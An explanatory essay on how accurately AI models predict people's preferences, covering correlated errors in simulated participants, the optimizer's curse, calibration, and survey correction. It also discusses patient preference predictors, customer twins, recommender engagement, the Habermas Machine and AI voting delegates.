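Newer models exaggerate less. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments, and asked the models to forecast the effects without simulating participants. Vivalt then compared the forecasts with results released after each model's training data ended. The table covers 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. The last column covers a smaller set of effects and subtracts the error due to chance in the experiments themselves.

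| Forecast | Average squared error | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for every effect | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |

The errors are in squared standard deviations of the outcome. For GPT-6 Astra, the last column implies a typical error of about 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 for predicting no effect every time. A simple experiment with about 280 participants would be similarly precise. When two of Astra's forecasts differed by one point, the real effects differed by 0.86 points on average. For GPT-4, the figure would be about half a point. The two studies used different methods and covered different topics, so better models may not explain all of this improvement. A few papers account for much of the remaining error.

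In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) correctly predicted 78% of outcomes for 276 field experiments in economics, but found that experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas could be especially hard to predict. An AI that serves a whole population will often face decisions involving these subjects.

### Why an average is easier to predict than a person

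A person's answer to an item is the group's average answer plus that person's deviation from it. These deviations add up to zero across the group, so the average contains almost none of the noise and individual taste that make one person hard to predict. The experiments of Ashokkumar and colleagues had about 1,700 participants each. With that many people in two equal groups, the measured effect has a standard error of only about 0.05 standard deviations. This gives a model a stable value to predict, and it can do so without any information about how participants differ.

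Subtracting one condition from the other also removes errors that the two share. If GPT-4 overestimates support for a policy by 10 points whether or not people have read a message, that error doesn't affect its estimate of how much the message changes support.

The correlation of 0.85 therefore does not contradict the 0.197 for the Columbia twins, because the first measures how well predictions rank treatments and the second measures how well they rank people. In another study, researchers in Jerusalem had GPT-4 write personality questionnaires based on a psychiatric manual and an astrology textbook. Before 600 people filled them in, GPT-4 estimated the average answer to each question, but not each person's answers. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* reports correlations of 0.71 and 0.85 with the real averages. The researchers cautioned that predicting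 averages does not show that a questionnaire measures differences between individuals.

An AI that needs only an average may not need models of individual people. Vivalt's forecasts came from a description of the experiment, without simulating people. The AI does need such models when its decision depends on who gains and who loses, for example when a plan with a high average rating would ruin a minority's sleep.

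### Errors that a million predictions share

In the building with three tenants, the AI predicted that all three would rate night repairs at 70, although one of them, a light sleeper, would rate them at 10. If the AI makes the same mistake in a city of a million tenants, a third of whom sleep lightly, its average prediction is 70 and the true average is 50. The average is 20 points too high in both the building and the city because every mistake is an overestimate.

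Statisticians describe such errors by their correlation. Let the error in each person's prediction have variance s², and let c be the correlation between the errors for any two people. The average of n errors has the variance

(1/n²) × [n s² + n(n − 1) c s²] = s² (c + (1 − c)/n)

The first term in the square brackets counts each person's own error, and the second counts every pair of people. As n grows, the part that differs between people shrinks towards zero, but the shared part, c s², stays the same. The table gives the standard error of the average when s is 1.

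| People | Independent errors (c = 0) | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

If the errors in predictions for different people have a correlation of only 0.1, the average of a million predictions is about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones. Going from 100 people to a million hardly improves it.

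The Columbia study suggests that a correlation of 0.1 is realistic. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer differed from the people's average by a mean of 0.352 standard deviations across the 164 outcomes, and that the difference was statistically significant for 105 of them. They compare this with the error from asking ten randomly chosen people, and the exact calculation, 1/0.352², gives about eight. A designer who wanted only the average could have learned about as much from eight or ten people as from all the twins.

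A rough value of c follows from the same data. The twins' answers varied about 63% as much as people's, and correlated with them at 0.197. In units of the human variance, the part of the error that differs between people is therefore about

1 + 0.63² − 2 × 0.63 × 0.197 = 1.15

The shared part is 0.352², or 0.12, which is about a tenth of the total.

Shared errors arise because one language model, trained on one body of text, produces every prediction. The Columbia twins were too accepting of algorithms in hiring, and simulating more people with the same model would have repeated that mistake. More detail about each person may not help. DAPLab, a Columbia research group, reports that richer persona descriptions made simulated answers more progressive. But Park and colleagues found almost no political lean in their twins, so the direction and size of shared errors depend on the system.

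Using simulations widely could also make shared errors last longer. The sociologist Josef Brüderl, quoted in taz, fears that simulated results will enter the data researchers use to produce later simulations. Errors in the earlier results would then look like evidence.

The usual standard error does not reveal this problem because it treats each simulated answer as though it came from a different person. For a million simulated answers, an AI would calculate a standard error close to 0.001 when the real uncertainty is 0.32. It would be most confident where it had run the most simulations, even though the extra simulations added almost no information.

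### Countries and groups

Errors can also cancel across a whole population but not within each part of it. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models received each person's country, income, health, values and other details, and predicted that person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. Their average errors were between 1.57 and 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for a regression trained on other people's answers in the same survey.

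The 0.43-point gap between the worst language model and the regression is comparable to the effect of marriage or unemployment on life satisfaction. Errors were largest for the least satisfied people, whom a public agency would most want to find.

The models also made countries look too similar. After adjustment for people's individual circumstances, countries' average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, but the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of it. They missed the high satisfaction of people in Mexico, Colombia and Peru and the very low satisfaction of people in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. These errors would partly cancel in a world average, but an agency that used the predictions to decide which countries needed help would still underestimate the need in Ethiopia.

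Pataranutaporn and colleagues trace the errors partly to training text, which comes mainly from rich countries with widespread internet access. The models gave too much weight to education, which people often write about as a route to a good life, and too little to income and a sense of freedom. To test whether the models rely on similarities in wording, the researchers gave them invented findings, for example that hearing unicorn voices makes people more satisfied and having a dinosaur companion makes them less satisfied, and then asked about phrases with meanings between the two. For three of the four models, predictions changed gradually with the similarity of the wording, although the researchers had given them no information about those phrases. One misleading association can therefore affect predictions for everyone whose description contains similar words.

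Correcting such an error can create others. When the researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that people in sub-Saharan countries usually report lower satisfaction, its errors there fell substantially, but its predictions for Latin America also changed. All four models were small or are now old, so current models' errors may differ in size.

Models also hide disagreement within groups. Nicole Meister, a Stanford researcher whom Miller interviewed, says that language models can "misportray and flatten a lot of groups". For example, 60 of 100 members of a church might oppose Sunday trading and 40 support it. A model that predicts opposition from all 100 gets the majority view right but misrepresents the 40 supporters. An AI that protects whoever fares worst, or that requires broad agreement, would then lack information it needs.

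Meister and her colleagues got more human-like variation when they showed the model how a group had answered a related question. This worked better for opinions than for tastes, since someone who likes war books may or may not like mysteries. Training on human data can help too. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a small model trained on social-science experiments matched the spread of people's responses 13.2% better than GPT-4o did. But a model can produce a realistic spread and still assign the minority view to the wrong people, as happened with the fine-tuned Columbia twins.

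Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested 45 models on 20 data sets, asking what share of a group would choose each answer. The score compares the model's error with the error from giving every option an equal share:

S = 100 × (1 − Σᵢ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ| / Σᵢ |Pᵢ − Uᵢ|)

Here P is the real distribution of answers, Q is the prediction and U gives each option the same share. A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting equal shares scores 0. If 80% of people choose yes and 20% choose no, a model that predicts either 62% or 98% yes scores 40.

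The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most of the others scored below 20, and nine scored below zero. The models did worse on specific demographic groups than on whole populations, especially on groups defined by religion or ideology. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where people mostly agree, but worsened them on questions where people are divided. Larger models scored higher, so models from 2026 may do better. Giving a model more time to reason had no meaningful benefit.

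### Errors in the difference between two actions

An AI comparing two actions needs only the difference between their average ratings. Even a large error shared across the population is therefore harmless if it is the same for both actions, but it often differs between them.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested three language models against an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Participants saw one of 11 interventions about climate change or none. The models simulated each person's beliefs, support for climate policies and willingness to act, on scales from 0 to 100. Their predictions for individuals were off by about 25 points on average, only slightly more than those of two regressions. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' error of 4.3 to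 4.4 points.

Choosing the prompt that best predicts individuals' answers can make the estimated effects less accurate. When Li and Ji gave the models examples of answers from similar respondents, all three models had their lowest errors for individuals, but the error in the estimated effects increased in eight of nine comparisons. For willingness to act, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt had the models reason from a psychological theory of how values lead to action. It reduced the error in the effects in eight of nine comparisons but did not consistently improve the predictions for individuals.

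One cause is that the models tied action too closely to attitudes. Belief in climate change and willingness to act correlated at only 0.11 in the human data, but at 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers and at 0.75 when it was given the theory-based prompt. An AI relying on such a model would predict that a campaign that changes minds will also change behaviour. The three models in this test were much weaker than those Vivalt used. Vivalt's good results also came from asking for effects directly rather than calculating them from simulated answers.

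### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Even when errors average zero, the option with the highest prediction usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its prediction is too high. An AI that picks this option therefore tends to get a worse result than predicted. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the "optimizer's curse".

It is easiest to see when all the options are equally good. Each predicted value is then the same true value plus an error, and the AI selects the largest error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the expected overestimate depends only on the number of options:

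| Options compared | Expected overestimate of the chosen option |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

When options are equally good, the AI loses nothing by choosing any of them, even though its forecast is wrong. But real options differ in value. If the true values of 100 options and the errors in predicting them both have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option has a predicted value 3.55 above the average option but a true value only 1.77 above it. The best option is 2.51 above the average, so the AI overestimates the option it chooses and loses 0.74 by not choosing the best one.

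Averaging over many people helps if their errors are independent. For a million people, the standard error of each option's average is then 0.001, and the best-looking of 100 equal options is overrated by only 0.0025. With a correlation of 0.1 between people's errors, it is overrated by 0.79. (This assumes that the shared error for one option is unrelated to the shared error for another.)

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each prediction towards what the AI would expect of a typical option:

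corrected value = typical value + w × (prediction − typical value), with w = V / (V + error variance)

V is the variance of the true values across options. In the example above, w is one half, so the correction reduces the predicted 3.55 to an accurate 1.77. If every option has the same error variance, the correction improves the forecast without changing the ranking. But it can change the choice when some predictions are less reliable than others. If V is 1, a familiar action with a prediction of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 has a corrected value of 1.6, whereas an unfamiliar one with a prediction of 3 and an error variance of 4 has a corrected value of 0.6. The method requires the AI to estimate how unreliable its predictions are, which is hardest for unfamiliar actions.

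If an AI underestimates the errors in its predictions of people's approval, searching harder for the best option can lead it to a worse one. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed this in 2022 with reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a chatbot's answer. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to predict its ratings. As they optimised answers more strongly for a small model's score, the large model's rating first rose and then fell. Errors of equal size on every option would not have caused the fall, because a higher prediction would still have meant a better option on average. The rating probably fell because strong optimisation finds unusual answers that the small model greatly overrates. An AI that searches millions of possible policies for the one with the highest predicted approval faces the same risk.

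### Calibration and abstention

Calibrated probabilities would let an AI allow for its errors. Vivalt asked each model for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and they contained it about that often. Errors also tended to be larger where the ranges were wider, so the width of a range gave some indication of how reliable the prediction was.

A model can be calibrated across a population and still be wrong about groups within it. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 people a 70% chance of accepting a plan. In one group of 900, 75% would accept, but only 25% of the other 100 would. The total is 675 + 25 = 700, so the model is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is wrong by 45 points about the smaller group. A designer can check calibration separately for each group, but estimating a group's acceptance rate to within five points requires answers from about 385 of its members,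 and this has to be repeated for every kind of decision and every group that matters. Even a probability that is correct for a group does not identify which of its members would refuse.

An AI can also abstain, acting only when its predictions are reliable enough and asking people otherwise. If it acts on a million people who each have a 95% chance of agreeing, about 50,000 will disagree. When their responses are independent, that total is predictable to within a few hundred, but the AI still acts against the wishes of 50,000 people whom it cannot identify. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm to them, which is small for a mistimed reminder but much greater for an unwanted medical procedure.

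Abstention also fails when the AI mistakes agreement between its models for evidence. A million twins running on one language model may all approve a plan because they share an error, and the AI would have no reason to stop. Luke Hewitt, one of the researchers behind the *Nature* study, told Miller that users need better measures of uncertainty and need to know whether their case resembles the cases researchers used to validate the model. He did not think they had that level of confidence in most cases.

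### Correcting the average with a human sample

The surest way to find a shared error is to ask some of the people. "Prediction-powered inference", which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, combines a small human sample with predictions for everyone. The AI surveys a random sample and also runs its models of the same people. In its simplest form, the estimate of the population's average answer is

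estimate = sample's average answer + λ × (average prediction for everyone − average prediction for the sample)

The original method sets λ to 1, and a later version chooses λ from the data. Suppose the models predict an average rating of 70 for a city's million residents. The AI asks 400 of them, who give an average of 58, while the models had predicted 69 for those 400. With λ at 1, the estimate is 58 + (70 − 69) = 59. The models overestimated by about 11 points, but the error is in both averages of predictions, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The predictions only correct for the sample being slightly less favourable than the city.

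This keeps the estimated average unbiased however bad the models are, provided that the sample is random and people answer the question the AI cares about. It fails if people who refuse the survey differ from those who answer it, if opinions have changed since, or if people react differently once they learn of the plan. Using a poor model may still waste effort. For an outcome with the Columbia twins' average correlation and spread, the best λ would be about 0.3, and setting it to 1 would make the estimate about 15% more variable than using the survey alone.

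The predictions add more when they distinguish better between people. With the best λ and predictions for a very large population, the variance of the estimate is the variance from the survey alone multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between predicted and actual answers across people.

| Source of the predictions | Correlation across people | Survey size that 400 answers plus predictions would match |
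|---|---|---|
| Columbia twins | 0.197 | 416 |
| Each person's earlier answer to the same question | 0.61 | about 640 |
| Perfect knowledge of the stable signal | 0.78 | about 1,030 |

The Columbia twins would add only as much as 16 extra interviews. So although a model can predict an average without modelling individuals accurately, it must model them accurately to add much to a survey that has already measured the average.

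Researchers can use the same approach for experiments. David Broska, a sociologist at Stanford, recommends running a small pilot study with both people and simulated participants to see how closely they agree, and therefore what mixture of the two would be most informative for its cost. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* likewise calls replacing human subjects with simulated ones unreliable, and studies ways to use predictions without replacing people.

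An AI cannot survey people about thousands of possible actions, but it can use its models to choose a shortlist and then survey people about those few. It should then ask a fresh sample about the final choice. If it uses the same answers to pick the winner and to report the winner's score, that score tends to be too high, because the selection favours actions the survey overrates, just as the shortlisting favours actions the models overrate.

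The correction protects small groups much less, and individuals not at all. If 5% of the city belongs to a minority, a sample of 400 contains about 20 of its members, and the standard error of their average answer is more than a fifth of the standard deviation. Lowering every prediction by 11 points also doesn't change how the models rank people, so the light sleeper still looks like everyone else. To avoid waking her, the AI has to ask her or let residents opt out of night repairs.

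## Field uses in medicine, marketing and public decisions

Whether a person model is accurate enough depends on what the AI could do instead of trusting it. Often it could ask. Suppose a wrong guess does 100 points of harm, and asking costs 10 points in delay and annoyance. If the model is right 75% of the time, acting on it has an expected loss of 25, so the AI should ask. In general, let p be the probability that the model is right, L the harm from a mistake and c the cost of asking. The AI should act alone only if

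(1 − p) × L < c, which means p > 1 − c/L

Here the threshold is 90%. It would be 99% if a mistake did 1,000 points of harm, and 50% if it did only 20. If 5% of people's replies misstate what they want, asking has an expected loss of 10 + 5 = 15 points, and the threshold in the first example drops to 85%.

When a person can't be asked what they want, a model only has to be more accurate than the next best guess, which in medicine usually comes from a relative.

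### When the patient cannot answer

If an unconscious patient's heart stops, doctors need to know whether she would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). In many countries, a relative has to make the choice the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question, what the patient would have chosen, and a moral claim, that this choice should determine treatment. A model can help only with the factual question. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, most people leave no written instructions, and those instructions that exist often don't cover the situation that arises.

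In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies in which people said what treatment they would want in imagined illnesses, and a relative or chosen representative predicted their answers. The predictions were right 68% of the time, and were no more accurate when the patient had picked the representative or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) treats 68% as close to the most that such surrogates achieve.

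In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative called the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about hypothetical medical situations and record their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences. A model would learn how these relate to treatment choices, then estimate how likely a particular patient would be to want a given treatment.

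Georg Starke and colleagues built the first predictor of this kind to use machine learning, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want CPR. One version used demographic data, another used information hospitals are likely to have on file, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

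As with digital twins, that figure needs to be compared with a baseline. If 70% of the participants wanted CPR, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been almost as accurate. The comparison with partners is still useful, because hospitals consult partners today.

A predictor that is no better than a relative can also help if the two make different mistakes. If a relative is right 68% of the time, a model is right 70.6% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 57% of patients and be right for about 84% of those. When they disagree, the model is right only 53% of the time, so the doctors know they have almost no evidence of what the patient wanted. In practice, both may fail on the same unusual patients, which would make their agreement less reliable.

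Accuracy also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. Suppose letting someone die who wanted CPR is four times as bad as resuscitating someone who did not. Doctors should then attempt CPR whenever the chance that the patient wants it is above 20%, so a prediction changes what they do only if it puts the chance below that. They therefore need calibrated probabilities. A single accuracy figure does not show how many patients the model puts below 20%, or whether it is right about them.

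The tests compare predictions with what people say now about a future illness, but their wishes can change when they become ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, citing a review by Auriemma and colleagues, reports that about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Even a perfect record of someone's earlier wishes could therefore differ from what they would want at the time of the decision.

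Medical records have another weakness as training data. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the data are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, because of historical mistrust and cultural differences. Records also document the preferences of marginalised patients less fully. A model trained on them may reproduce differences in which patients doctors talked to rather than in what patients wanted.

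### Personalised predictors and their critics

Rid and Wendler's predictor infers a patient's wishes from those of similar people. Critics objected that this fails to respect her even when the prediction is right, because it ignores her own values and reasons. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), which Rid and Wendler co-wrote, proposes a personalised version. It would be a language model fine-tuned on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records, questionnaires and interviews.

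Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they cite the Swiss predictor and the 85% figure from the first version of Park's study as grounds for optimism. The 85% figure is weaker support than it appears because it is measured relative to people's own consistency.

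*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test in Singapore in which 15 people aged 41 to 68 trained a language model to act as their proxy in decisions about CPR. Participants chose the activities and goals of care that mattered most to them and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives who disagree. In each one, they made their own choice before seeing GPT-4o's recommendation and reasons, and their feedback went into the prompt for the next round.

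The National University of Singapore's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, reports that participants said they agreed with an early prototype of the proxy in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. But in nine of those 65 cases, the participant had first chosen the opposite and accepted the proxy's view after reading its reasons, so the proxy matched people's first choices in only 56 cases, or 75%. Predicting the group's majority choice in each scenario would have matched 53, although this method has an advantage because the majorities are calculated from the same 15 people's answers.

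In the nine reversals, people may have thought harder about a difficult question, or they may have deferred to a fluent argument. Sim and colleagues conclude that the participants and the proxy influenced each other. The difference between reconsidering and deferring is crucial for an unconscious patient, who can't be persuaded or object.

Language models may not be the best tool for learning one person's moral choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave them 20 examples of an individual's decisions about who should receive a transplant, and their predictions of that person's other decisions improved little or not at all. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also remain undecided, so the examples contained enough information that the language models did not use.

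Some objections would remain even if accuracy improved, including that a language model does not understand the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that knowing whether a patient wants treatment is useful even if nobody knows why. They add that a model could point to evidence for relatives to weigh, such as an old email in which the patient told a friend that he would never want to live without being able to communicate.

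*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that this kind of example poses a dilemma. If John's email exists, his family can read it themselves, in context, and do not need a model's prediction. If nothing relevant exists, the predictor is unhelpful. The argument is strong against a system that only returns a prediction, but weaker against one that searches 30 years of correspondence for the email, which no relative could finish before the doctors need an answer. It also doesn't rule out that many weak clues could add up to a useful prediction.

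Other critics say that autonomy includes working out which preferences to act on, as well as getting what one prefers, and that no prediction can do this for the patient. The same objection applies to a relative's guess, so it is a better argument for asking people early than for preferring relatives to models. Earp and colleagues expect relatives and doctors to use the model's prediction along with other information, and do not want the decision left to the model alone.

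Critics also disagree about how accurate a predictor must be. Biller-Andorno and colleagues argue that a predictor used to overrule relatives should be clearly more accurate than they are. Earp and colleagues think a predictor that is only as accurate as relatives could still spare them some distress and help patients who have no one to speak for them. Six of Sim's 15 participants could not name a person they would trust with the decision.

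The hardest problem is checking whether a prediction of a patient's wishes was right, because the patient may die or may recover with different wishes. Researchers can test predictors on healthy people's answers to hypothetical questions, but *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that existing models neglect the setting, timing and relationships that shape real decisions, such as those made in the first days after a severe brain injury.

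Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style's proposal avoids much of this by having the model draft a person's written instructions while the person can still correct them. Prediction then makes it easier to ask people what they want, but does not replace asking them. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* also says that inferred preferences must never replace a patient's current account when the patient can take part. People may approve a plausible draft too readily, as the nine reversals suggest, so they should answer the main questions before seeing it.

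### A bank's customer twins

A badly worded bank offer does so little harm that asking customers how to word it isn't worth the trouble. Wording guided by the model only has to work better than the bank's usual message.

*A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes two field experiments at a bank with about 330,000 customers, from a working paper that the consultancy Oliver Wyman and Columbia Business School released in September 2026. The bank's existing models helped select customers for credit card and payroll-transfer offers. One group received the bank's normal messages. For the other, digital twins built from account and spending data helped choose how to present the offer. Card conversions were 6% higher with the twins, though this result was only marginally significant, and payroll-transfer conversions were 25% higher.

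These are relative gains. If 2% of customers normally accept an offer, a 6% gain raises the rate to 2.12% and a 25% gain raises it to 2.5%. Such gains can be worth a lot to a bank, but twins could produce them while predicting most individuals poorly.

The experiments also do not show that the twins caused the gain, because customers in the twin group received more varied messages. Variety alone might help, for instance if people stop noticing a message they have seen several times. The bank could settle the question by adding a third group that receives the same mixture of messages, but with each customer getting the message the twins chose for someone else. If, for example, 2% of customers accepted the usual message, 2.4% accepted a shuffled one and 2.5% accepted one chosen by their own twin, modelling individuals would account for only a fifth of the gain.

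Oliver Wyman funded the research and employs the paper's first 12 authors, so an independent replication would be valuable. The outcome is also narrow, because a conversion shows that a customer accepted an offer, but not whether the card was good for them or whether they would endorse the decision a year later.

Many firms already hold the data for such twins. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins from a long-running German household survey. They liken the survey data to the mixed records companies accumulate. The twins' best correlation across people was 0.59, but the test questions came from the same survey as the personas, so the result does not show how well the twins would predict reactions to a new offer.

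### What people click and what they want

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos that people see, have far more data on individuals than any survey collects, mostly clicks and viewing time. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled a platform that wants to give users what they value but can observe only this engagement. Each user in the model has an impulsive side, which may keep watching without thinking, and a reflective side, which cares whether the time was well spent.

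As a simplified example, suppose Leila opens an app to see a message from a friend, which she values at 10 points. The app then plays videos, and each one lowers her total by 1 point because she would rather spend the time on something else. On reflection, she would stop immediately, but after each video there is a chance that she will watch the next one on impulse.

| Chance that impulse keeps her watching after each item | Average number of videos | Average value of a visit to Leila |
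|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | +6 |
| 90% | 9 | +1 |
| 95% | 19 | −9 |

A platform that measures success by viewing time will count each row as an improvement on the one above. By the last row, visiting the app is worse for Leila than not visiting, so her reflective side deletes it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that their full model produces this pattern, in which engagement rises steadily until users suddenly quit. Another user might watch 19 videos because he enjoys them all, and a system that has data only on viewing time cannot distinguish him from Leila. Collecting more clicks won't help, just as watching Tom smoke for longer does not reveal whether he wants to quit.

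Field evidence suggests the gap is large. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 smartphone users, some of whom could set limits on their future use. They estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

Audits have compared what algorithms select with what users say they want. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed about 800 Twitter users the posts that the platform's algorithm had picked for them in early 2023 and the newest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm's selection contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Users slightly preferred it overall, but not its political posts. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the hostility but could also have shown people less from the other political side. Stated preferences are an imperfect guide too, since users might on reflection want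 to hear from people they disagree with.

Amanda Agan and colleagues audited two Facebook algorithms in the United States and India, one that ranks posts in the news feed and one that suggests new friends. People react to posts quickly, but usually think for longer before adding a friend. The news feed favoured posts by friends from the user's own ethnic or religious group, while the audit detected no such bias in the friend suggestions. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that a model trained on hasty behaviour will learn biases that users do not endorse. The two algorithms differ in other ways, but a laboratory experiment by the same team supports this explanation.

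A designer can use this result by giving deliberate choices more weight than reflexive ones, or by occasionally asking people whether they were glad to have seen something. Both methods require the system to predict a different target, and neither removes the incentive to change users' tastes.

Some wants also depend on what everyone else does. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks. The average was about $59 if other students kept using it, yet students would on average have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to stop. An AI relying on correct predictions of whether each student would leave alone would recommend keeping the app, while one relying on correct predictions of their answers about the collective choice would recommend the opposite. Public decisions are often collective choices.

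### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses models of individual people to help a group find a statement that its members can support. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024 and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about reaching agreement through open discussion. Each member writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts many group statements. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. Members then criticise the resulting statement, and the machine produces a revised version in the same way.

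The voting rule matters as much as the predictions. Suppose three members of a group of five rank the drafts A, B, C, and the other two rank them C, B, A. A rule like the machine's, which favours a draft that would beat each of the others by majority vote, selects A, even though two members rank A last and nobody ranks B last. In a group this small, one error about one person can change the result. If the model wrongly predicts that one of the three prefers B to A, the rule selects B.

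In experiments with 5,734 people in total, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views also moved closer together. The team got similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public. However, the human mediators were ordinary participants whom the researchers paid for good statements, so the experiments do not show that the machine can match a professional mediator.

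Tests of an earlier version of the system suggest that the predictions themselves are useful. In 2022 Bakker and colleagues compared that version with a similar system that drafted statements but did not rank them by predicted approval, and people preferred the full system's statements. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to reject the result, so the statements did reflect what particular people had written.

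These are favourable conditions for a person model. The model is given the person's written opinion on the question, it only has to rank a few drafts, and the person can reject the result minutes later. Success here gives little reason to expect accurate predictions on questions the person has said nothing about.

The machine also doesn't check facts, so a group that shares a false belief may get a well-written statement of it. Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, told the Guardian that some minorities may be too small to influence a group statement even if the decision affects them most. Selecting statements for approval may also favour vague wording. Drivers and cyclists can both accept that "the council should balance the needs of all road users", but the council still wouldn't know whether to build a cycle lane.

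Sara Fish and colleagues addressed the minority problem by producing several statements instead of one. Their method, generative social choice, selects a set of statements so that every sufficiently large group with a shared view gets one that represents it. They proved that this guarantee holds if the language model predicts agreement perfectly, then tried the method on opinions about personalised chatbots. Of 100 participants, 93 felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by the five statements. A group smaller than a fifth of the participants is not guaranteed a statement of its own.

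### Delegates that vote or negotiate

Unlike the Habermas Machine, which returns to its members for approval, a delegate would act for a person without asking each time. The closest real example is WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues developed in 2019 with an American charity that takes donated food to organisations in need. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model of how they would weigh considerations such as travel distance and poverty, mostly by choosing between two possible recipients at a time. For each donation, the models rank the possible recipients, and the system counts these rankings as votes to produce a recommendation.

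Participants were confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the researchers found that the resulting policy distributed food more fairly. The task suited this method because the same kind of decision recurred, a few known factors described each option, and people could inspect their own models. The method is a small-scale version of the decision procedure from the beginning of this subject, with equations in place of language models.

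César Hidalgo has proposed a much broader use, a digital representative for every citizen that could vote on legislation. Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo tested part of the idea in 2024 with policies from the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Fine-tuned language models predicted individuals' choices between policies better than a rule that assumed everyone supported all the proposals of the candidate closest to their politics. This baseline is sensible because a citizen who votes for a party today accepts its whole programme, but it is easy to beat on policies where many supporters disagree with their own candidate.

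Joshua Yang and colleagues compared GPT-4 and Llama 2 with people who had voted on how to spend a city budget. The models' votes depended on the order of the options and the voting method, and tended to produce less varied results than people's votes did. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a test by Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia in which GPT-4 chose whichever option came first 63% of the time. Shuffling the options separately for each delegate would stop this bias from favouring one proposal, but the bias would still add noise to every vote.

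Errors that favour one side are more dangerous than errors that largely cancel out, because they can reverse a vote even when delegates misread fewer people. Suppose 52% of voters support a proposal. If delegates misread 10% of supporters and 10% of opponents, they will cast 51.6% of votes in favour, and the proposal still passes. If they misread only 5% of supporters and no opponents, support falls to 49.4% and the proposal fails.

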